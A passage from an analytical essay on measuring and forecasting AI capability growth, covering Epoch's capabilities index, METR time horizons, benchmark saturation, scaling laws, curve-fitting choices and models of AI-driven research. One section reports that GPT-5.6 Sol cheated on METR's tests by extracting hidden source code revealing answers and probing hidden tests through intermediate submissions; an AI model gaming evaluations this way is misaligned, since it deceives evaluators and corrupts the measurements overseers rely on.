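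Estimates of acceleration also depend on the scale. Epoch AI found that progress sped up in 2024 by 90% on the ECI and by 40% on METR's horizons. In November 2026, METR estimated that capabilities at the AI company Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR based that comparison on the ECI, as thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The factor would be smaller on a scale that put less distance between the top models.

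Some conclusions hold whichever scale we use to measure ability. If ability stopped rising altogether, every measure that ranks systems correctly would go flat. If ability only rose very slowly, whether it had plateaued could depend on the scale, because a small gain in points can be a large gain in hours. Ord proves that if a quantity shows singular growth, meaning that it reaches infinity at a finite date in a mathematical model, so does its logarithm. But if a quantity merely grows faster than exponentially, its logarithm may not.

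A measure can become infinite without the system's capability becoming unlimited. In another of Ord's examples, engineers track how long a system runs between mistakes. That time becomes infinite when the system stops making mistakes, but the share of correct answers only reaches 100%. METR's horizon behaves somewhat like this. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on tasks of the kind METR uses, but another system could still be far more capable, by solving harder problems or using much less computation.

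### How the ECI joins benchmarks together

According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. No single benchmark therefore covers the whole period of interest. The ECI combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method. It adapts item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams.

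Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(C - D)}}$$

$C$ is the model's capability (its ECI), and $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope $\alpha$ determines how steeply scores rise around that point. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to climb from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

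Models that took several tests link those tests. Suppose that model A took only an easy benchmark and scored 50%, model C took only a hard one and scored 50%, and model B took both, scoring 88% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one. If both slopes are 0.1, the formula puts B 20 points above the easy benchmark and 20 points below the hard one. So C is 40 points above A, although they have no test in common. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

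Those two numbers are arbitrary, so a model at 160 isn't twice as capable as one at 80, but the index can be used to compare distances between scores. Epoch AI explains that, in theory, a 10-point jump should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. But this equality comes from the S-shaped formula, which treats a rise from 50% to 73% on a test as the same gain as a rise from 73% to 88%. Another S-shaped curve could fit the scores about as well and rank the models almost identically, yet give different distances between them.

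The index is also a poor guide to specialists, since a model that is excellent in one field and weak in others may get a low score. Developers can tune models to do well on popular benchmarks, which inflates the score without a matching gain on other tasks. Epoch fits the index to the scores of AI models, so no number on it marks the human level, and no one can tell from a rising ECI alone when machines passed people.

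### One number for many abilities

Some critics of the idea of superintelligence, including the computer scientist Ernest Davis, object that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can keep increasing. *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a reply at If Anyone Builds It, accepts that premise but points out that humans outclass chimpanzees even though animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either. It argues that a similar gap could open between machines and people.

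This reply works for rankings. If one system beats another on virtually every task, it comes out ahead however the tasks are weighted, and superintelligence is defined as that sort of lead. The reply doesn't work for claims about rates, which depend on the weights. Suppose a system starts with equal scores in mathematics and in learning from experience, then doubles its mathematics score while the other stays the same. Its average rises by 50% with equal weights and by 90% with nine-tenths of the weight on mathematics.

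The choice of which abilities to measure matters in practice. Ord cites the researcher François Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills. On this view, a model that gains skills only through more data and computation has not become more intelligent. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, a complex board game that tests whether AI systems improve by playing it repeatedly, and reported that they struggled to do so. At the time, the best ECI score was more than 30 points above the original GPT-4's.

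### Where METR's tasks run out

METR pays skilled people to do each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives a model each task several times and fits a curve to show how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The curve is S-shaped like the ECI's, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty.

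The time a task takes humans is an uneven measure of how difficult it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming a straight-line relationship between human time and difficulty. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model family that improved steadily would appear to advance quickly through the 2-to-30-minute range and then slow down.

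There are also too few long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January, the number that take people 8 hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but only five of those 31 take 16 hours or more. Once a model solves most of the long tasks, the task length at which it would fail half the time is outside the range of the data, so the estimate depends on a few results and the assumed shape of the curve. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore labels measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The upper end of the range for Opus 4.6 was already 11 times the lower end. Longer tasks are hard to add because timing one person on a month-long task takes a month, and that person may fail.

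Cheating made one result almost impossible to interpret. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same test software. On one task the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. On others it used intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. Counting such attempts as failures, as METR normally does, gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with a range of 5 to 40. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

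The lowest and highest of the three estimates are more than four doublings apart, and METR considered none of them robust. It used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That was reasonable for a decision about one model, but a figure that relies partly on the trend can't also be evidence that the trend continued.

METR has since built a harder set of tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The paper's full title includes the warning that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. This raises the top of the scale, but mostly for work whose results can be checked. In *The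 Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam draws on data about how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that horizons are far shorter on real research tasks than on benchmarks, and that the gap is growing.

### When a full score looks like a plateau

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reported two scores for that model on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came from the harness, the software that passes information between a model and its test. The lower score used ARC Prize's standard harness, which it treats as the fair basis for comparing companies. The higher score used features OpenAI had designed to manage what the model keeps in its context. Whether the test can measure much more improvement therefore depends on which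 harness is used.

AI scores also rose close to the maximum on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of its hardest mathematics problems. The best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version with 43 problems and then solved the last one that no AI had solved, and that Epoch then declared the tier saturated.

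Once models score near the top of a test, a chart of their scores will flatten whatever happens to their ability. For example, with Epoch's difficulty and slope for the original ARC-AGI puzzles, models whose ECI starts at 140 and rises by exactly 14 points a year would have expected scores of 25% at the start, then 86%, 99% and 99.95% over the next three years. The yearly gains shrink from 61 percentage points to 13 to less than 1, even though ability rises at a constant rate. If ability had risen twice as fast in the third year, or not at all, the final score would have differed by less than one percentage point.

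Errors in a test's answer key can make scores level off below 100%. If the key is wrong for 10% of the questions, a system that answers every question correctly will usually score about 90% and appear to be stuck there. This is a practical problem. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the corrected edition dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

To show a real plateau, researchers would have to find scores flattening on several tests with plenty of room left at the top, then check the failed questions for flaws. A jump from near zero to 60% in a few months doesn't prove that ability started growing faster either, because scores rise quickly when models cross the steep middle of the S-curve.

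Estimates become less precise even before a model saturates a test. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tries to measure the length of task the model can complete 50% of the time without writing out its reasoning. The model had solved so much of the test suite that this length could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour.

Combining benchmarks delays this problem but does not remove it. Anthropic computes its own version of the ECI, and hugobowne writes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that most of the benchmarks in that version were too easy for Claude Mythos Preview, which made the model's score less certain. In Epoch's public figures, the 90% range is 2.3 points wide for GPT-5.1 and 6.4 points wide for the stronger Claude Fable 5. Part of the difference is due to GPT-5.1 scoring close to GPT-5, whose score Epoch fixes at 150. But at 14 points a year, 6.4 points is more than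 five months of progress, so a short pause or burst in progress at the frontier could go unnoticed.

### Scoring answers that no person knows

An ordinary test needs an author who knows the answers. Above the human level there may be no such author, but checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, so testers can set problems that they cannot solve but whose answers they can check.

The most direct way to measure intelligence above the human level is to set problems that nobody has solved. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set does this with mathematics. It is named after Paul Erdős, who left hundreds of open problems. If a machine solves one of the problems in the set, it has done something no person had done, and it can't have copied the answer from its training data. But a person might also have been able to solve it, since some problems stay open only because few people have tried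 them. Nobody knows in advance how hard the remaining problems are, so three solutions this year and six next year need not mean that ability doubled. Each problem can be used only once, because a published solution soon ends up in training data.

Someone still has to check the solution. A program called Lean can check a mathematical proof written in its formal language step by step, equally well whether the author is a student or a superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues mention AI systems that have produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many of them formalised in Lean, and a formalised proof of a conjecture about quantum speed-ups. They also mention "candidate refutations" of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain logic puzzles are, but a claimed refutation is worth little until someone has verified it.

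The proof checker Lean verifies only that a conclusion follows from the stated assumptions. If a formal version of a conjecture accidentally contains contradictory assumptions, a machine can prove it at once without resolving the original question. People have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. They also have to judge whether the result matters, because Lean accepts correct proofs of unimportant facts too.

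Contests can compare two systems without needing a correct answer. The systems play chess, attack and defend a computer network or bargain with each other, and the result shows which was better on that occasion. Because the opponents improve too, the test never saturates as a fixed exam does. But games against people stop giving useful information once a machine is far ahead. A player 800 Elo points below the machine should score about one point in a hundred games, and a player 1,600 points below should score about one in ten thousand. Testers then have to measure the gap between human and machine through a chain of intermediate programs. If A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the chain doesn't produce a ranking, and any ranking it does produce covers only one kind of contest.

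A tester can also create problems by starting from the answer. For example, multiplying two secret prime numbers is quick, but recovering them from the product gets harder with every added digit. The tester knows the answer without having to solve the problem, can generate new problems so that memorising answers doesn't help, and can make them as hard as necessary. The tester can therefore measure exactly how large a problem a system can solve.

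The size of the largest puzzle a machine can solve may be a poor guide to its intelligence. On puzzles where every extra yes-or-no choice doubles the work, the score would barely rise even if the machine improved enormously. On puzzles with an easy general rule, a machine that finds the rule can go from solving small cases to solving huge ones in one step. Averaging over many families of puzzles would help, but someone has to choose the families and their weights. The Legg-Hutter measure covers all computable tasks and specifies their weights, but no computer can calculate the result.

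### Judgement

All four methods work best on tasks where answers can be checked quickly and automatically. Developers train models on the same kinds of task, because the checks used to score tests can also be used in training. Ord warns that ability in areas without such checks could level off even while measured efficiency rises without limit. A general measure therefore has to include work whose quality must be judged, such as choosing a research direction.

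Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a November update in which METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are a useful start because they identify an area where a steep rise in time horizons hasn't yet carried over.

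But this kind of test depends on markers who are better judges than the machine. If a model becomes better than they are at designing evaluations, a low mark could mean that its design is poor or that the marker has misunderstood it. METR could still build the evaluation and see whether it predicts how later models behave. The same approach works for a research proposal or an economic forecast, however capable the model is, but markers have to wait until the experiment is done or the predicted events have happened.

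## Extending past trends

Forecasters usually extend a trend. They choose a quantity to track and a type of curve to describe it, fit the curve to past measurements and read off later values. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) re-examines METR's best-known forecast, which followed these steps. METR tracked the 50% time horizon of the leading models since 2019, chose an exponential curve and found a doubling time of about seven months. It concluded that within five years AI systems would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month. Other analysts have made different choices and reached different conclusions from much the same data.

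### How the choices affect the answer

The choice of quantity alone can determine the result. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that AI research has run into diminishing returns. Yearly spending on it rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But no model can score above 100% on MMLU, so the gains had to shrink as models neared the top. METR's horizons, which have no maximum, grew exponentially over the same years.

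Another chart in El Louadi's paper shows the prediction error of leading models falling smoothly, with no sign of acceleration. El Louadi calculated that line from the growth of training compute, using a formula that assumes error falls smoothly as compute grows. The line would look the same even if models had begun to gain far more from each unit of compute, so its smoothness is not evidence against such a change.

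Ge and her co-authors fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off, to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Its inflection point, where growth starts to slow down, fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. The sigmoid fitted the measured horizons much more closely than METR's exponential did, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340.

As Ge and colleagues say, that comparison isn't fair. They fitted their curve to minimise errors in the horizon itself, while METR minimised errors in its logarithm. A ten-minute error is small for GPT-5 and enormous for GPT-2, which could only do tasks that take people a few seconds. The newest models therefore almost entirely determine the fit when errors are measured in minutes, whereas using logarithms gives every doubling since 2019 equal weight. The sigmoid also has three adjustable constants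 to the exponential's two, and because there are so few models, nobody held any back to test either curve.

### What scaling laws can predict

The best-tested curves in AI relate performance to inputs instead of dates. A neural scaling law describes how a model's error falls as its developers use more compute, more data or a larger model. The standard form for compute is

$$L(C) = a + bC^{-c}$$

$L$ is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text in material it wasn't trained on, and $C$ is the compute used for training. The constant $a$ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because what someone will write next isn't always predictable. Developers estimate $a$, $b$ and $c$ from small training runs. If $c$ were 0.05, halving the avoidable part of the loss, $L - a$, would take $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as much compute.

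Extending a trend works well within one family of models. A company can train a few small models, fit a curve to their losses and predict the loss of a much larger one before paying to train it. Genewein and colleagues call such scaling laws highly predictive, at least over a limited range. But the formula contains no dates, so it can't show when anyone will buy the compute. It also doesn't show which abilities a model will have at a given loss. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and arithmetic is a tiny part of that text, so a model could learn to add with hardly any change in its loss.

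Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, tested how well several curves predict performance on particular tasks. They fitted each curve to smaller training runs and compared it with larger runs that they had held back. The standard form, a power law plus a constant, gave the best prediction on 5% of the language tasks and 4% of the image tasks. Their own curve was best on 75% and 69%. On a chart with logarithmic axes a pure power law is a straight line, and theirs is a chain of straight segments joined by bends. With a single bend, it can be written as

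$$y = a + \frac{b}{x^{c}} \left[1 + \left(\frac{x}{d}\right)^{1/w}\right]^{-kw}$$

Here $x$ can be compute, data or model size, and $y$ is the error or score. The bend is at $d$ and changes the slope by $k$. A smaller $w$ makes it sharper. Each additional bend multiplies the second term by another bracket of the same form, with its own values of $d$, $k$ and $w$. With no bends, the formula reduces to the standard one.

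Simple laws sometimes failed completely. In "double descent", a larger model or dataset makes performance worse for a while before improving it again, and a power law can't fit this because it can't change direction. Simple laws also failed when Caballero and colleagues trained small models to add four-digit numbers. The curve bent sharply at about 415 training examples, and the team could predict the rest of it only after including runs with at least 720. To test whether noise was to blame, they generated noise-free data from the fitted curve, but they still needed points up to 415, practically at the bend. They conclude that there is no known way to extrapolate past a sharp bend that lies well beyond the data.

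Later researchers have made the method more flexible. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) treats extrapolation as inherently uncertain and replaces the single best curve with a Bayesian estimate over a range of curves. The range can allow for an unseen bend but can't show where it is. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) adds a second power-law term to the formula for loss, so bends matter even for loss, the quantity that scaling laws predict best.

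### How fast time horizons have grown

Extending capability over time is harder, because the forecaster has to assume that budgets and discoveries will keep arriving as they have. METR's own estimates of the doubling time vary with the period and the set of tasks:

| Models included | Task suite | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | Both versions | about 200 days | 3.5-fold |
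| Since 2023 | Original | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | Enlarged, January 2026 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | Enlarged, January 2026 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The two middle rows cover the same period and mostly the same models. METR changed the tasks and the software that runs them, and the doubling time fell by a fifth.

The exponential pattern is more secure than its rate. Fithian points out that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, so the method doesn't build in the trend. The reanalysis also estimated each model's ability directly from its successes and failures. After rescaling, these estimates nearly matched the log horizons it calculated from METR's data with a standard straight-line method, which suggests that the steady rise doesn't depend on how analysts convert human time into difficulty. Extending the trend does depend on that conversion, because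 tasks longer than today's could be unusually easy or hard for their length. The doubling time would then change even if the pace of AI research didn't.

The other main index, Epoch AI's capabilities index, also began to rise faster. Epoch AI dates the change to April 2024. If the index has recently risen about 14 points a year, and that is 90% faster than before, the earlier pace was about 7 points a year. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, five months later, in September. Unless the estimated date is off by several months, reasoning models can't fully explain the faster rise. Also, a line allowed to change slope at a date chosen after seeing the data will always fit that data at least as well as a straight line.

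An analyst who suspects such a change has to decide how much history to use. Caballero and colleagues found that data from before a sharp bend are often useless for predicting what comes after it, which favours a fit that starts in 2024. But that fit uses fewer models, so a few unusual ones can change it a lot.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of 12 hours. Reaching a working month, about 167 hours, would take 3.8 more doublings. AI would get there in January 2027 if the horizon doubles every 89 days, and in March 2028 if it doubles every 200 days. The estimate of Opus 4.6's horizon ranged from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, which widens the forecast to between June 2026 and late October 2028. Even this range assumes that one of the past rates will continue.

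### Why a distant ceiling doesn't show

Suppose horizons follow a logistic curve. Their percentage growth rate then falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling they have reached, so at a hundredth of the ceiling, that rate has slowed by only 1%.

The time left is just as easy to calculate. If $s$ is the share reached, the ratio $s/(1-s)$ keeps growing exponentially at the original rate, and it equals 1 at half the ceiling. The number of original doubling times until then is

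$$\log_2 \frac{1-s}{s}$$

The table applies this to an original doubling time of 131 days.

| Share of ceiling reached | Current doubling time | Original doubling times left to half the ceiling | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 132 days | 6.6 | 2.4 years |
| 5% | 138 days | 4.2 | 1.5 years |
| 10% | 146 days | 3.2 | 1.1 years |
| 20% | 164 days | 2.0 | 0.7 years |

All four current doubling times fall well within METR's published range of 89 to about 200 days. An analyst could not tell the first row from pure exponential growth and would have trouble telling the last row from it, even though growth there is less than nine months from falling to half its original rate. METR's change of tasks alone shifted the estimated growth rate by as much as a ceiling at five times the present level would.

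A nearby ceiling is no easier to detect from the horizons themselves. On a logistic curve at 20% of its ceiling, the horizon is 20% below what exponential growth would have produced. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a modelling mistake had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, which is as large as the effect of that ceiling. One of the original study's main authors had already warned, in a January note for METR (2026), that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

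Better data could at least rule out close ceilings. If analysts could show that the growth rate had fallen by less than 20%, a logistic ceiling would have to be more than five times the present level. That would guarantee room for a fivefold increase, which takes less than a year at 131 days per doubling.

The guarantee also depends on the shape of the curve. On a Gompertz curve, another common S-shape, the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of the ceiling to the present level. At 1% of the ceiling, one further doubling lowers the growth rate by 15%, so the slowdown would be visible while the ceiling was still far away. METR's doubling times have become shorter in recent years, which is evidence against a Gompertz curve but only weak evidence about a logistic one. Growth could also stop at a hard limit without slowing first.

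### The same problem in epidemics

Epidemiologists have tried to forecast turning points from daily data on a well-understood process. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted a model of infection under lockdown to Spain's active COVID-19 cases up to 29 March 2020. In the model, any lockdown bends the curve downwards at first. A strict one then ends the epidemic, while a weak one leads to a second, slower exponential rise. The model closely matched past cases but gave only a 26% chance that the lockdown would bring cases to a peak.

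Cases peaked around 18 April. The government had tightened the lockdown on 30 March, the day after the data ended, so the 26% may have been a fair estimate under the earlier rules. AI forecasters have the same difficulty, because investors and governments can change course in response to the trend the forecaster is extending.

To check whether perfect data would help, the team then simulated an epidemic that the lockdown failed to control and fitted the model to complete, error-free counts from the growth phase. A wide range of futures still matched those counts, and in 3% of them the epidemic came under control. Adding more days of data didn't always narrow the range. Castro and colleagues therefore warn against reading a bend in the curve as proof that the epidemic will stop.

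Forecasts of other diseases had similar problems. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, which covers the Zika outbreaks in Brazil, found that estimates of the final number of cases stabilized only once the data extended slightly past the turning point. *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases* used theoretical models to show that chance can make the final size of an outbreak very uncertain even when the rates of infection and recovery are known exactly.

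Epidemiologists know from the start that an epidemic can't infect more people than there are. Nobody knows the corresponding limit for time horizons, and the bounds from physics are too remote to supply one. But much of what drives AI progress, such as the construction of data centres, is visible years ahead.

### Plateaus that researchers have announced

In the nine months after METR published its first time-horizon study in March 2025, horizons grew about sixfold, doubling every three and a half months. This growth contradicts the belief, held by many researchers in late 2024, that AI capabilities were levelling off.

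The researchers may still have been right about the method they were watching. Ge and colleagues treat a model's capability as the product of its base model and the reasoning training added to it, and fit a separate S-curve to each. Their fit puts the inflection point of base models at 21 November 2024. On this account, base models did start to improve more slowly, but gains from reasoning training kept the slowdown from showing in overall capability. The evidence for that date is thin because almost every later model in their data used reasoning, leaving few measurements of base models alone.

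Ge and colleagues also prove that if a fixed number of technologies multiply together and mature one after another, growth in their product slows in stages and stops after the last one matures. The product first grows at the combined rate of all the technologies, but each one stops contributing to that rate once it passes its inflection point. A constant growth rate therefore requires new technologies to arrive as fast as old ones mature. Anyone who extends METR's exponential is implicitly forecasting more breakthroughs on the scale of reasoning, while a forecast of a plateau assumes there will be none soon.

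A logistic curve is past half its ceiling after the inflection point, so on their simple sigmoid no model could have more than twice the horizon of one released after June 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 came out that November with a horizon of 4.9 hours, and Opus 4.6 reached 2.4 times that three months later. In June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 2.3 times Opus 4.5's horizon even on METR's strictest way of counting. The wide ranges around these figures leave some doubt, but together the results make the simple sigmoid unlikely.

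The two-part version is harder to test. It puts the inflection point of reasoning at 6 June 2026, and its forecast diverges from METR's exponential only after about 3 July 2026. By then METR's tasks could no longer measure the best models reliably. In its February progress report, METR (2026) had already described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. The later report that GPT-6 Astra finishes tasks that amount to a working week counts against a plateau, but it is based on a different set of tasks. Ge and colleagues wanted to show that the exponential forecast was fragile, and never claimed that their own was rigorous. Their point about breakthroughs holds even if their dates are wrong.

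### Inputs that could run out

Because the curve gives so little warning, forecasters also look at the inputs that drive it. Genewein and colleagues think effective compute might keep growing without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade, which would make it about a thousand times larger. They consider it equally possible that the current approach will reach its natural limits by then.

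Text is the input with the most obvious limit, since people have written a limited amount of it. Under a common rule for efficient training, data grows with the square root of compute. If compute for the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, each year's model needs twice as much text. A developer who has used an eighth of all suitable text would then run out in three years. Genewein and colleagues expect that data AI systems generate themselves, by acting in simulations or in the real world, could replace the missing text fairly smoothly. That seems most plausible for programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the results, and less plausible for work that depends on judgement.

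Electricity sets a looser limit. If energy efficiency improves as fast as computing power per dollar, power use grows in step with spending on AI hardware, about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the successor to a one-gigawatt data centre would use about 100 gigawatts after five years. After nine years it would use more than all the world's power stations now produce, which is roughly 3,500 gigawatts on average. Genewein and colleagues see current investment in power supply and gigawatt-scale sites as a reason to expect growth until 2030, which is compatible with these figures.

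Capital would run out sooner. Spending on AI hardware has been growing 2.5-fold a year. If it took 0.5% of world economic output and its share kept growing at nearly that pace, it would absorb all of that output in about six years. Investors would stop long before then unless AI had made the economy grow much faster. Chip supply may limit growth even earlier, because a new factory takes years to build and, until it opens, extra money raises chip prices more than production. The current growth in spending therefore has to end within several years, but this arithmetic doesn't show which year.

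Toby Ord expects appreciable slowing from 2027 on. This could happen even while budgets grow, because reinforcement learning, which trains reasoning models by rewarding successful attempts, cannot keep expanding as fast as it has. It began with a small share of training compute, so developers could expand it much faster than their total budgets. Raising its share from 1% to 50%, for example, multiplies its compute by fifty, on top of the growth in the total. Developers cannot repeat that increase, and once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of the budget, it can grow only about as fast as the budget does. If this rapid expansion drove much of the acceleration since 2024, the 89-day doubling time was temporary.

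One reply is that developers have already replaced one slowing method with another and may do so again, though one success is weak evidence that they will. A second is that AI systems might speed up the research themselves, which would make the past rate of discovery a poor guide to the future rate. A third is that progress doesn't depend on spending alone, and a rough calculation supports this.

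Genewein and colleagues put the growth of effective compute at 11.25-fold a year before rounding. If spending stopped growing, better chips and better algorithms would still give 1.5 × 3 = 4.5-fold. If each doubling of the time horizon takes the same multiplication of effective compute, a doubling time of 131 days would then lengthen to about 211 days. On these assumptions, AI progress would return almost exactly to the seven-month doubling that METR first reported, the pace that drew attention to its chart in 2025. The true doubling time could be longer, since some algorithmic gains seem to appear only when budgets grow.

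## Equations for AI that improves AI

Extending a trend treats new algorithms as something that arrives at a given rate, however good today's systems are. Once AI systems do part of the research, that rate depends on the systems themselves, and a forecaster needs a model of the feedback. Economists and computer scientists mostly use differential equations, which give a quantity's speed of change at each level it can have. The simplest one for this purpose is

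$$\dot{A} = kA^p$$

where $A$ is capability, $\dot{A}$ is its rate of change, $k$ is a constant and $p$ is the growth exponent. Dividing by $A$ gives the percentage growth rate, $kA^{p-1}$. If $p$ is 1, that rate never changes and growth is exponential. If $p$ is above 1, the rate rises as capability rises, and if $p$ is below 1, it falls. At $p = 0$ capability rises in a straight line.

Each doubling takes $2^{1-p}$ times as long as the one before, which is 13% less time for $p = 1.2$ and 15% more for $p = 0.8$. The table shows the total time in years if the first doubling takes one year.

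| Doublings | Growth in capability | $p = 0.8$ | $p = 1$ | $p = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8-fold | 3.5 | 3 | 2.6 |
| 10 | thousandfold | 20 | 10 | 5.8 |
| 20 | millionfold | 101 | 20 | 7.2 |
| 30 | billionfold | 424 | 30 | 7.6 |

At $p = 1.2$, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into 7.7 years, and the modeled capability becomes infinite. With $p = 0.8$, the system has improved 46-fold by then.

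The two cases are hard to tell apart in early data. After two years, capability is 4.5 times its starting level in one case and 3.7 times in the other. That gap of about 22% is only slightly larger than the largest changes in METR's March correction. Real data are harder to interpret than this example because budgets and chip supplies are also growing, which speeds up progress whatever $p$ is.

### Two brakes on research

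The exponent $p$ says nothing about why research speeds up or slows down. For that, recent models of AI borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe research in general. Ord writes it as

$$\dot{A} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology, $L$ is the number of researchers and $\delta$ is their productivity. The other two symbols represent factors that slow technological progress.

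- $\lambda$, which is at most 1, measures duplicated effort. Two teams may make the same discovery, and large groups are hard to coordinate. If $\lambda$ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 62%.
- $\beta$, which is above 0, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If $\beta$ is 0.5, each doubling of technology cuts the percentage growth rate that the same researchers can achieve by 29%.

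With a fixed number of researchers, technology's percentage growth rate keeps falling, so its growth can't even be exponential. Jones attributed the steady growth of modern economies to exponential growth in the number of researchers.

The two brakes combine into the research returns, $r = \lambda/\beta$, which is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If a field had employed twice as many researchers in every year of its history, and its technology had started from almost nothing, the equation implies that its technology would now be $2^{\lambda/\beta}$ times as high, or $\lambda/\beta$ doublings higher.

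### Putting AI into the workforce

Now suppose AI systems do all the research. Let $A$ be their computational efficiency and $C$ the amount of computing power they run on. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so $L = CA$. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

$$\dot{A} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

With $C$ constant, this is the simple equation again, with

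$$p = 1 + \lambda - \beta$$

The exponent $p$ is above 1 exactly when $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, or equivalently when $r = \lambda/\beta$ is above 1. If $\lambda = 0.7$ and $\beta = 0.5$, then $r$ is 1.4 and $p$ is 1.2. Swapping the two values makes $r$ about 0.71 and $p$ 0.8. A modest change in $\lambda$ and $\beta$, which are both hard to measure, can therefore change which case in the table applies.

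The speed of growth depends on $\beta$ as well as $r$. Since $p$ equals $1 + \beta(r-1)$, a small $\beta$ keeps $p$ close to 1 even when $r$ is well above 1. If $\lambda$ were 0.07 and $\beta$ 0.05, $r$ would still be 1.4, but $p$ would be 1.02. Ten doublings would then take 9.4 years instead of 5.8, and growth would reach infinity after 73 years instead of 7.7. For several years, nobody could distinguish this growth from an ordinary exponential.

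The equation also assumes that people do none of the work. If AI and human researchers can replace each other freely, and AI supplies a share $s$ of the total labour, the effective exponent is $1 - \beta + \lambda s$. With $\lambda = 0.7$ and $\beta = 0.5$, it is 0.5 when people do all the work and passes 1 only when AI does 71% of it. Disappointing returns from early automation therefore don't rule out acceleration later.

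A similar loop has already run with human labour. The economist Michael Kremer modelled the last million years on the assumption that better technology supported more people, who then had more ideas. He found that the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size. The loop weakened once societies stopped having more children as they grew richer. The corresponding link in the AI version is $L = CA$, which would weaken if efficiency gains stopped producing more useful research labour.

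Ord notes that this is strictly a model of a "labour explosion", in which the number of researchers grows but their ability stays fixed. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on raising their own intelligence whenever that would be more productive.

### Solomonoff's infinity

Computer scientists had closed the loop well before economists took it up. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used two equations:

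$$\frac{dc}{dt} = Rx \qquad\qquad \frac{d \ln x}{dt} = ac$$

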